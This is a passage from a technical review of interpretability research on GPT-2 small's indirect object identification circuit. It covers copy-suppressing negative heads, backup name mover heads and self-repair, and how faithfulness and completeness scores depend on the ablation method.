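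To see how much of 10.7's behaviour this accounts for, they removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of tokens in the text that earlier components predicted most strongly. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They then compared the damage with that from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}} = 76.9\%.$$

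$D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions, which is 0 when the predictions don't change.

The figure depends on the measure and on how strict the filter is. Copy suppression explains 45% if one instead adds up the size of the change in loss on each token. The same filter also preserves more than half of the effect of many other heads, though it works best for head 10.7. When McDougall and colleagues let head 10.7's attention depend only on the predicted tokens' unembedding directions, they recovered just 25%, or 61% after allowing for similar words and fitting two extra numbers per token. Copy suppression is clearly the head's main role, but a simple match between prediction and text doesn't fully determine where it attends.

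McDougall and colleagues don't know why such heads form. The heads may keep the model from being overconfident, since removing head 10.7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models. Unlike GPT-2 small, those models have no dropout and use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

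### How the negative heads make up for the loss

On an IOI prompt, the name mover heads write "Mary" into the residual stream at END. The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, suppress this kind of prediction by attending to "Mary" in the text and lowering its logit. When we remove the name mover heads, the prediction is weaker, so the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and subtract less from the logit difference.

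McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by replacing only the input that the negative heads receive from the name mover heads with values from three-name prompts. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names. Head 10.7's attention to IO exceeded its attention to S1 by only 0.08, and for head 11.10 the gap was 0.0006.

They also estimated how much of the self-repair comes from this. If $x_c$ is a later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and $y_c$ is its contribution afterwards, that head's share is

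$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over all the later heads. A head that goes from −1.5 to −0.5 has repaired 1.0, even though it still favours the wrong name. Together, 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39%. (The text says that all three name mover heads were ablated, but the caption of the corresponding plot mentions only those in layer 9. This makes no difference to 10.7, which can't respond to 10.0 because the two are in the same layer.)

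The negative heads can also compensate for each other. If 10.7 has already suppressed a word, 11.10 has less to suppress, so 11.10 suppresses the word more when 10.7 is ablated.

### What do the backup heads respond to?

The backup heads account for much of the remaining 61%, and their mechanism is different. McDougall and colleagues studied how the name mover heads' OV matrices combine with later heads' QK matrices for 141 names. They found that when a name mover head copies a name, the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less. Removing the name mover heads therefore makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary", which raises its logit.

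This describes the change but doesn't identify the signal behind it. For most backup heads, the signal doesn't appear to be the unembedding direction of "Mary", even though the name mover heads write along that direction and it helps to control the negative heads. McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from what the later heads' queries receive from the name mover heads and 10.7, which made little difference to how much most backup heads contributed. They also added increasing multiples of 9.9's output to the backup heads' queries. Adding only the part along the unembedding direction didn't steadily reduce these heads' attention to IO, as it should have if that direction were the signal.

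The name mover heads must therefore write something else that makes the backup heads attend elsewhere, but McDougall and colleagues could not identify it. Even for head 10.7, the part of the name mover heads' output perpendicular to the unembedding direction influenced attention slightly more than the part along it.

Rushing and Nanda suggest an explanation that fits these results. Perhaps many heads can copy names, and the first one to detect that a name is needed copies it and leaves a signal that it has been copied. If we ablate that head, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name instead. They call this general picture the iterative inference hypothesis, because each layer refines the current prediction instead of carrying out one fixed step.

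Rushing and Nanda give two pieces of evidence from GPT-2 small. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even when no head has been ablated. And when they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name mover heads read, the backup heads started copying names too. In GPT-2 medium, they found a head, 21.1, that writes less when its own output is added to its input, as one would expect if the output included a "done" signal.

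But they consider the hypothesis speculative, and some heads don't fit it. For example, previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have backups. The evidence suggests that "backup" is a misleading name for what these heads do in general. They are name-copying heads that do little copying on IOI prompts.

### Layer norm and individual neurons

Some self-repair occurs without any change in other heads' outputs. Removing a head's output often reduces the scale that the final layer norm divides by, which increases the effect of everything left in the residual stream on the logits. The same rescaling distorts direct logit attribution.

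Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers and models. They warn that the figure is rough because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to avoid extreme values. How often the scale shrinks also depends on the type of ablation. On the 2% of tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the scale shrank 100% of the time with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation.

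Layer norm probably repairs less on the IOI task, where it rescales the difference between two logits instead of one large logit.

Individual MLP neurons can repair the loss from an ablation in much the same way as the negative heads. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If we ablate the early component, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In each case, a few neurons in the last MLP did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

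Different neurons contribute to self-repair on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens Rushing and Nanda examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly in opposite directions, and these changes largely cancelled out. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Measuring the shift to other heads

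Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured what happens in GPT-2 small when the three name mover heads are missing, and tested a general method for finding backups. They set the three heads' outputs to zero and recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference:

| | Intact model | Name mover heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name mover heads | 2.52 | 0 |
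| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Removing the three heads eliminated a direct contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference, but the logit difference fell by only 0.28. The eight backup heads' contribution roughly tripled, rising by 1.11, while that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17. The backups therefore provided just under half of the heads' compensation. The other 133 heads include 10.7 and 11.10. If those two supplied 39% of the compensation, as they did in McDougall and colleagues' experiment, they would account for about 0.9 of the 1.17. This estimate is rough because that experiment used different prompts and a different ablation.

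### Finding backups by their growth

If a backup does nothing until another head fails, studying the intact model won't reveal it. Gong and colleagues show this with a simple case in which the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1 - q)\,a\right] w .$$

Here $w$ is the push towards the right answer, $q$ is 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they are missing, and $a$ is the backup's activation. When $q = 1$, the backup has no influence on $w$, so ablating it changes nothing and its gradient is zero, just as for a head that never matters. When $q = 0$, $w$ depends entirely on $a$.

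Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates every head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name mover heads removed. It ranks heads by how much their effect grows:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\left(z_R - z_{R+u}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_0 - z_u\right).$$

The logits are $z_0$ for the intact model, $z_u$ without head $u$, $z_R$ without the three name mover heads, and $z_{R+u}$ without all four. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens with higher probability. Raising all logits equally doesn't affect the prediction, so it counts as a change of size 0.

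Gong and colleagues tested whether this ranking puts the eight known backups above the other 133 candidates. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution method they ran on the intact model. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal scored 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. The ranking is weaker at the top than the AUC suggests, with four of the eight backups in the first eight places and about six in the first 20.

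The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the three name movers in the damage their removal did, how much it changed the output, and their depth in the model. When they removed the 16 closest matches instead, the average AUC fell to 0.40. They also repeated the test with the layer norms held fixed, and the AUC rose to 0.983. The backup heads' effects still grew about 80% as much, so rescaling by the layer norms is not the main reason for the growth.

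The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 partly reflects the choice of comparison, though. Measuring how much each head attends from END to IO in the intact model also identifies the backups, with an AUC of 0.96. This works because the backups already behave partly like name mover heads, putting an average of 0.19 of their attention on IO, compared with 0.03 for other heads. The attention test requires knowing what kind of head to look for, whereas conditional co-ablation only requires knowing which heads to remove.

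### The freezing test

A head's contribution may grow without mattering to the model's answer, so Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' growth matters by removing the name mover heads while freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the top eight heads from Gong and colleagues' own ranking instead lowered it by 0.90.

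Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across four sets of prompts, so the result for the known backups is not far outside the range for random heads. The evidence is stronger for the heads from the ranking. The backups' direct contribution had grown by 1.11, but freezing them caused a drop only about half that size. Other heads probably compensate again. For instance, head 11.10 has less to suppress when the backups write less of "Mary".

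A large drop in the logit difference from freezing heads doesn't necessarily mean that they are backup name mover heads. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference grew, the top eight often included 10.7, and freezing those eight lowered the logit difference by 1.62. When frozen, 10.7 keeps suppressing "Mary" as strongly as it does when the name mover heads are present.

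Ablating the two groups together shows the same dependence between them. Removing the three name mover heads lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone (0.67). Even then, about half of the original logit difference remained and the model's accuracy was 71%, so the eight backups are not the only reason the model still succeeds.

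### Why the drop is 11% here and was 5% before

Gong and colleagues' logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 11%, which is about twice the percentage that Wang and colleagues reported for removing the same three heads. Part of the gap arises because Gong and colleagues started from a lower logit difference, so the same loss is a larger percentage. On Wang and colleagues' baseline of 3.56, a loss of 0.28 would be 8%. The rest comes from a larger absolute loss, 0.28 compared with about 0.18.

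The baseline is lower because the prompts differ. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, each in both name orders. Gong and colleagues' main experiment used one template, "When [A] and [B] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", with the indirect object always named first. They sampled 96 prompts for each of four random seeds.

The larger loss could come from the prompts or from the ablation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, while Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which also removes the constant part of a head's output. Removing that part may do extra damage. But zero ablation also tends to shrink the residual stream the most, and the layer norm then makes up for some of the loss, so zero ablation could make the overall loss larger or smaller.

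Gong and colleagues also tried other ablations, including mean ablation, but they report only how well each one recovered the backups (an AUC between 0.941 and 0.974), not how far the logit difference fell. So we can't tell how much of the extra loss came from the prompts and how much from the ablation. The percentage also varies within their study. When they scaled the three heads' outputs down to zero in steps, the logit difference fell from 2.583 to 2.357, a drop of 9%. In both studies the model keeps around nine tenths of its logit difference, but we can learn little about the heads themselves from the gap between 5% and 11%.

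### Do the backups switch on?

Gong and colleagues call the backups "dormant" and say that removing the name mover heads activates them. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. In their view, later components respond to earlier ones by a fixed amount at all times, and ablation merely reveals this. They express a later component's contribution as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\,\lambda ,$$

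where $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier component's signal on their ablation scale (1 when intact, 0 when removed). If $\gamma$ is negative, the later component contributes more as the signal gets weaker, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

The formula can describe both backup heads and negative heads in the IOI circuit. With invented numbers, suppose a backup head has an own contribution of 1.0 and a $\gamma$ of −0.6. It contributes 0.4 in the intact model and 1.0 when the signal is gone. A negative head with an own contribution of −0.4 and a $\gamma$ of −1.0 goes from −1.4 to −0.4. Losing the signal makes the backup head start to look helpful and the negative head do less harm, but both heads respond to the signal in the same way.

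Ahmad and colleagues developed the idea mainly on true-or-false questions in four larger models. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded significantly to the signal. They fitted a line to each component's response at three signal strengths and used it to predict the response at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach fit the formula, and all seven were counterweights.

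Gong and colleagues' measurements support this view. They reduced the name mover heads' outputs to zero in four equal steps, and the size of the backups' outputs rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% relative to the intact model. If the backups switched on only when the name mover heads failed, their outputs would change little at first and then jump. The backups were also active before any ablation, contributing 0.57 to the logit difference.

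Three of the ten heads did not fit the formula. A straight line also describes only how strongly a head responds, not what the backup heads read from the name mover heads' output, a question McDougall and colleagues also left open.

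## How much of the behaviour do the three heads account for?

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the direct effect of the three name mover heads was 98% of the logit difference, but removing them lowered the logit difference by only 11%, because later heads compensated for most of the missing effect. Removing the same heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit, instead of from the whole model, lowers the logit difference by about 19%.

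The backup heads also contribute and other heads subtract, so the positive contributions add up to more than the total, and even the 98% isn't a share in the usual sense.

### Preferring the right name and predicting it

These percentages all refer to the logit difference, which measures only which of the two names the model prefers. The 99.3% success rate that Wang and colleagues report and the failures that Mehta counted in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* are also based only on this preference.

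Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a stricter test and found an accuracy of 79.7% on 300 prompts. They let the model generate three tokens, always taking the most probable one, and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the indirect object's name, so both "the" and "John" counted as failures. They describe their result as within the range Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues gave no accuracy measured this way, so the 79.7% and the 99.3% don't contradict each other.

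Most of the failures involved one object, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys, compared with 19 of 255 for the other seven objects. In four more samples of 300 prompts, overall accuracy was higher, up to 85.7%, but the model still failed on at least 75% of the prompts with keys. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report which words it produced instead. Since "gave the keys to the" is a natural phrase, in many of these failures the model may have predicted an article rather than the wrong name.

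### Faithfulness and completeness

To score a circuit $C$, Wang and colleagues knock out every head outside it and average the logit difference over IOI prompts. They call this average $F(C)$, and write $F(M)$ for the same average in the whole model. They then test the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model. For the 26 heads,

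$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46,$$

which is 13% of the model's 3.56. The circuit therefore achieves 87% of the model's performance, although this figure depends on the method of ablation.

A faithful circuit can still be missing important parts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one works. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but it would leave out half of the mechanism. They therefore also require completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model should stay similar when we remove the same heads from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

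$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example, removing the known sub-circuit leaves an empty circuit that can't do the task, while the model still succeeds with the other one.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. They found small gaps between the circuit and the model for ten random subsets and for each whole class of heads. The three name mover heads are one of these classes, so the circuit imitates the model fairly well even without them, presumably because it includes the backup heads.

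Wang and colleagues next searched for subsets that would make the circuit fail. According to the algorithm in the appendix, they drew ten random candidates at each step and added the one whose removal changed the circuit's score most, though in the main text they write that they maximised the gap itself. The search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The faithfulness figure is also 87%, but only by coincidence.

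These subsets mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. They list four subsets, three of which include head 9.9. One consists of name mover heads 9.9 and 9.6, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous token head 2.2. When certain combinations of heads are missing, the circuit no longer describes the model well.

### Minimality and the three heads

The last criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude heads that do nothing for the task. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other heads for which

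$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, removing the head must matter at least once some other heads are gone. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference. The lowest scores belong to backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, each of which lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

For the name mover heads and most of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues removed one head after another and recorded what was left:

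| Removed from the circuit | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.62 | |
| 9.9 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| 10.0 as well | 1.91 | −0.35 |
| 9.6 as well | 2.11 | +0.20 |
| Backup heads 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1 as well | 1.37 | −0.74 |
| Backup heads 11.2 and 9.7 as well | 0.81 | −0.56 |

The starting value of 2.62 doesn't match the gap of 0.46 between the complete circuit and the full model. The model's logit difference is 3.56, so the circuit's should be 3.10. At 2.62, the circuit would achieve only 74% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, so the changes in the table are more informative than the absolute values.

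Removing 9.6 improves the circuit's performance. The minimality score is an absolute value, so this improvement appears as a 6% contribution even though the head lowers performance. Path patching showed that 9.6 has a large positive direct effect, so its influence on later heads must lower performance here by more than its own output raises it.

Removing the three name mover heads causes a total drop of 0.51, and then removing the six backup heads causes a further drop of 1.30. This doesn't show that the backups matter more in the intact circuit, because they are removed later, when fewer heads remain that could replace them. Removing head 11.2 causes a drop of 0.42, more than removing any one of the name mover heads, even though 11.2 mostly writes the subject's name when no heads have been removed.

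The effect of removing a negative name mover head also depends on which other heads are missing. Removing 11.10 alone raises the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 3.13, a gain of 0.51, and removing 10.7 alone raises it to 3.27, a gain of 0.65. Removing both raises it to 4.07, a gain of 1.45, which is more than the 1.16 that the separate gains add up to. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that each negative head suppresses the name more when the other is missing.

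### A smaller circuit with a better score

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads. It consists of the three name mover heads, the four S-inhibition heads, both previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. This circuit has 13 heads instead of 26, but its gap from the model is only 0.1, so by this measure it achieves about 97% of the model's performance.

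The smaller circuit probably scores better partly because it lacks the negative heads, which reduce the logit difference. But it does poorly on completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the small circuit, the model kept far more of its performance. The small circuit lacks, for example, the backup heads that take over when name mover heads are removed. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, though, so the larger circuit's 13 additional heads don't fix the incompleteness in the hardest cases.

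The comparison also shows how weak the minimality criterion is. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality. A circuit is quasi-minimal if removing at least one of its components makes it unfaithful, and locally minimal if removing any single component does. It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components makes it unfaithful, and cardinally minimal if the model contains no smaller faithful circuit.

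A locally minimal circuit can still contain a group of unnecessary components. Suppose one head adds 1 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1. Removing either head changes the logit difference, but removing both does not. If faithfulness is the only requirement, the 26-head circuit isn't subset-minimal, because it contains a 13-head circuit that is more faithful. Wang and colleagues kept the other heads because they also wanted the circuit to be complete.

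Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. For minimality, they added random paths to the circuit and measured how much its score changed when they removed one of the added connections. They counted a connection in the original circuit as unnecessary if removing it had no more effect than removing an added one. They also tested whether the rest of the model still carries information about how well the full model does on each prompt. The IOI circuit failed both tests, as well as a strict test of whether it performs as well as the full model. The tests set an ideal standard, and only one of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models passed as many as two of them.

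### When contributions add up

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways components can combine. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one of them is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately to a sum.

They built a small example of each from two attention heads. If $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, the three gates compute

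$$\text{AND: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \text{ADDER: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each head writes 1, except that head B writes 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The table shows how much of the output we lose by removing heads.

| Gate | Output with both heads | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
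| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The separate losses add up to the joint loss only in the ADDER gate. In the AND gate, each head appears to account for 100% of the output, and in the OR gate, neither appears to account for any of it. If we instead start with both heads missing and restore one, the AND gate recovers none of its output and the OR gate recovers all of it.

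Chen and colleagues used this asymmetry to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They label a connection AND if it matters only when removed, OR if it matters only when restored, and ADDER if it matters both ways. If the two searches aren't equally strict, some ADDER connections end up in the other groups. To check the labels, they compared removing one connection into a component with removing two. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little damage.

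On the IOI task, the OR gates that Chen and colleagues find almost always join heads of the same class, such as several S-inhibition heads that feed one backup name mover head, but an ADDER gate joins the name mover heads at the output. This is compatible with how little the model loses without the name mover heads, because Chen and colleagues cut individual connections and, as in path patching, the later heads don't adjust. The direct contributions of the three heads can therefore add up even though the effects of removing the heads don't.

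None of the three gates describes 9.6 well, because removing an input from these gates never increases the output. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, allow for such cases by giving each component three numbers instead of one. They measure how much adding the component reduces the model's prediction error for every combination of the other components. From these gains they compute

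$$U = \text{smallest gain}, \qquad R = \text{gain alone} - U, \qquad S = \text{largest gain} - \text{gain alone}.$$

$U$ is the component's unique contribution, $R$ is its redundancy and $S$ is its synergy. If we measure gain by the gates' output, each head in the OR gate has a redundancy of 1, each head in the AND gate has a synergy of 1, and the heads in the ADDER gate have only unique contributions.

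Aghilar and colleagues computed these values for ten heads of the IOI circuit, which required evaluating all 1,024 combinations. They found that head 9.6 has a negative unique contribution, so adding it to at least one combination makes the prediction worse. This agrees with the minimality table, where the circuit did better without 9.6.

### Measuring the interactions

Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved an exact formula for the part that single removals miss. Let $L$ be the drop in logit difference when we replace the outputs of a set of heads with their values from another prompt. For two heads,

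$$L(A, B) = L(A) + L(B) + I(A, B),$$

where $I$ is the interaction between them. It is 1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. For three heads the formula has an interaction for each pair and another for all three together, and the number of terms roughly doubles with each additional head.

Head 9.9 is not the only name mover head for which removing information from an IOI prompt and restoring it in a three-name prompt give very different results:

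| Head | Loss when removed | Gain when restored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | 0.378 | 0.821 | −0.443 |
| Sum | 0.199 | 4.481 | −4.282 |

Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68. The three heads account for 5% of this drop if we add up their individual losses and 122% if we add up their individual gains. Neither sum measures the effect of changing all three heads at once.

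The gains are probably so large because the three-name prompt doesn't contain "Mary". If we restore 9.9's output there, the negative heads can't attend to "Mary" to suppress it, and the backup heads can't copy it. On the IOI prompt, both kinds of head can respond.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues identified which heads change their role when all three name mover heads are removed. Head 10.7 changes the most. Removing it normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but without the name mover heads, removing it lowers the logit difference by 0.27. Backup head 11.2 also goes from harmful to helpful, and removing backup head 10.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.31 instead of 0.05. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name mover heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have almost the same effect as before.

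Interactions also affect the circuit as a whole. Removing its 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, which is more than the 3.68 from removing every head in the model. Removing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. This isn't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 0.46, because the replacement values came from single prompts instead of averages. The interaction between the two groups was −2.52. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed.

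### Does a head's effect change when an earlier head changes?

Such large interactions might suggest that a name mover head's measured effect holds only under the exact conditions of the measurement. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this for one S-inhibition head and one name mover head. Let $Y(a, b)$ be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head writes $a$ and the name mover head writes $b$, with $a'$ and $b'$ as replacement outputs. They measured

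$$\left[Y(a', b) - Y(a', b')\right] - \left[Y(a, b) - Y(a, b')\right],$$

which is the change in the name mover head's effect when the S-inhibition head changes.

In the median run, the effect of a given name mover head output on the logits changed by only about 2.6% of its typical size. A repeat on 24 new prompts, with the criteria fixed in advance, also found small changes in all eight templates. The S-inhibition head may still be important to the name mover head. The experiment sets the name mover head's output by hand, so the S-inhibition head can't influence that output by redirecting the name mover head's attention.

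Kadu and colleagues' result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found. Vaidvanathan and colleagues changed the whole prompt, including its names, while Kadu and colleagues changed only one earlier head. Kadu and colleagues treat their finding as exploratory, partly because they could not establish whether the effect is more stable for this pair of heads than for control heads.

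## Does the circuit's faithfulness score survive a change of method?

Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness as 87% using one method of ablating everything outside its 26 heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in several other ways, and the results varied widely.

They started from a mismatch between how the circuit was described and how it was scored. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a diagram of connections, in which, for example, the S-inhibition heads feed the name mover heads' queries. But they scored it by knocking out whole heads, which leaves every connection among the circuit's 26 heads in place, whether or not it is in the diagram.

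### Ablating connections instead of heads

A head reads the sum of what earlier components wrote. Let $a_u$ be the output of component $u$ and $\tilde a_u$ its replacement. If we ablate whole components outside the circuit $C$, a head $h$ in the circuit reads

$$x_h = \sum_{u \in C} a_u + \sum_{u \notin C} \tilde a_u .$$

If we ablate connections instead, it reads

$$x_h = \sum_{(u \to h) \in C} a_u + \sum_{(u \to h) \notin C} \tilde a_u .$$

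In the second case, the same component can pass its real output to one head and a replacement to another.

As an invented example, suppose the name mover heads add 4.0 to the logit difference and a negative name mover head responds by subtracting 1.5, so the full model's logit difference is 2.5. Suppose also that the circuit diagram has no connection from the name mover heads to the negative head. If we ablate only whole heads outside the circuit, the negative head still responds and the logit difference stays at 2.5. If we ablate the connections missing from the diagram, the negative head no longer receives the prediction of "Mary" and might subtract only 0.5. The circuit's logit difference would then be 3.5, or 140% of the model's value.

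Miller and colleagues found higher scores when they ablated connections. When they also followed the token positions the circuit specifies, the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%. They call this concerning. A circuit that scores 150% is as far from the model's behaviour as one that scores 50%. They don't trace the excess to particular connections, but the negative heads are a plausible cause, because they suppress "Mary" partly in response to the name mover heads.

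### Six choices that move the score

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. For the IOI circuit, they measured the effect of six choices:

| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Alternative | Score with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | whole heads | connections | higher |
| Replacement value | average over three-name prompts | value from one three-name prompt | lower |
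| Token positions | those the circuit specifies | all positions treated alike | lower |
| Size of the reference set | about seven prompts per template | more prompts | higher |
| Name order | ABBA and BABA together | BABA only | higher than for ABBA only |
| Order of averaging | ratio of the averages | average of the ratios | higher |

The second effect was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads (p = 0.00001) but not when they ablated connections.

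Resample ablation and a small reference set may both lower the score because they leave more irrelevant detail from individual prompts in the replacement, and the more there is, the more it can disturb the circuit. Resample ablation is in effect mean ablation with a reference set of one prompt, so the replacement contains all the details of that prompt. In an average over $n$ independent prompts, these details shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, to about 38% of their original size with seven prompts and 10% with 100.

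Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, where these details had an obvious effect. When they replaced the whole model's activations with averages, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from single prompts about athletes from other sports, accuracy fell to 0%, because those activations carried information about a wrong answer.

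The gap between the two name orders suggests that the circuit describes the model's behaviour better for BABA than for ABBA prompts. This fits Franco and colleagues' later finding that GPT-2 small uses rather different circuits for the two orders.

### When the average is faithful but the prompts are not

The order of averaging matters because a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on any prompt. In this invented example, the circuit gives the same logit difference on two prompts that the model treats very differently:

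| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Prompt 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 300% |
| Average of both prompts | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio, which gives a perfect score of 100% here. If we instead take the ratio for each prompt and average the two, the score is 180%. Neither score shows that the circuit is too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other.

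On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Such scores can arise when the model's logits for the two names are nearly equal, because the score is a ratio with their difference as the denominator. In Mehta's sentences about Lisa and Katie, for example, the model's mean logit difference was 0.02. If the circuit's logit difference were 3.0 on a sentence where the model's was 0.02, the score would be 15,000%.

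We can therefore learn little about the circuit from the extreme values, which also make the average of the ratios a poor summary. But the extreme values can't explain the wide spread in the middle half of the prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend that researchers report the worst case as well as the average.

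### The ablation is part of the task

Miller and colleagues argue that some choices about how to ablate have no correct answer, because different ablations require the circuit to do different things.

To predict "Mary", GPT-2 small has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over the three-name prompts preserves the signal that a name should follow, so the circuit only has to output the right one. Replacing them with zeros removes that signal too, so the circuit must also contain the heads that make the model output a name. This is a harder task, so a circuit could score well with averages and badly with zeros even if both measurements are correct.

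Miller and colleagues show that whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on the ablation method, even when the model's algorithm is known exactly. They used a tiny transformer whose weights were written from a short program by a compiler called Tracr. After each symbol, the model outputs the share of symbols so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. One connection, from the input to the attention head, contributes only the positions of the symbols. These positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation of the connection changes nothing. Zero ablation deletes them, and the model fails.

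This affected an earlier comparison in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which tested three automatic search methods on this model. The answer key included the connection, as zero ablation requires, but the searches used resample ablation and did not fully recover the circuit. When Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the answer key and had all three methods ablate connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

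### What this means for the three heads

The faithfulness score measures the circuit as a whole, but the evidence that heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 are name mover heads comes mainly from other tests. Wang and colleagues computed the copy score from the weights and measured the heads' attention and logit scores in the intact model, so these results don't depend on the choice of ablation. Path patching results do depend on the replacement prompt, but Zhang and Nanda found the same three heads with a different patching procedure.

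A high faithfulness score would not have been evidence of copying either. The score measures only the final logits, not what each head writes, so a circuit could score 100% even if we had misunderstood every head in it.

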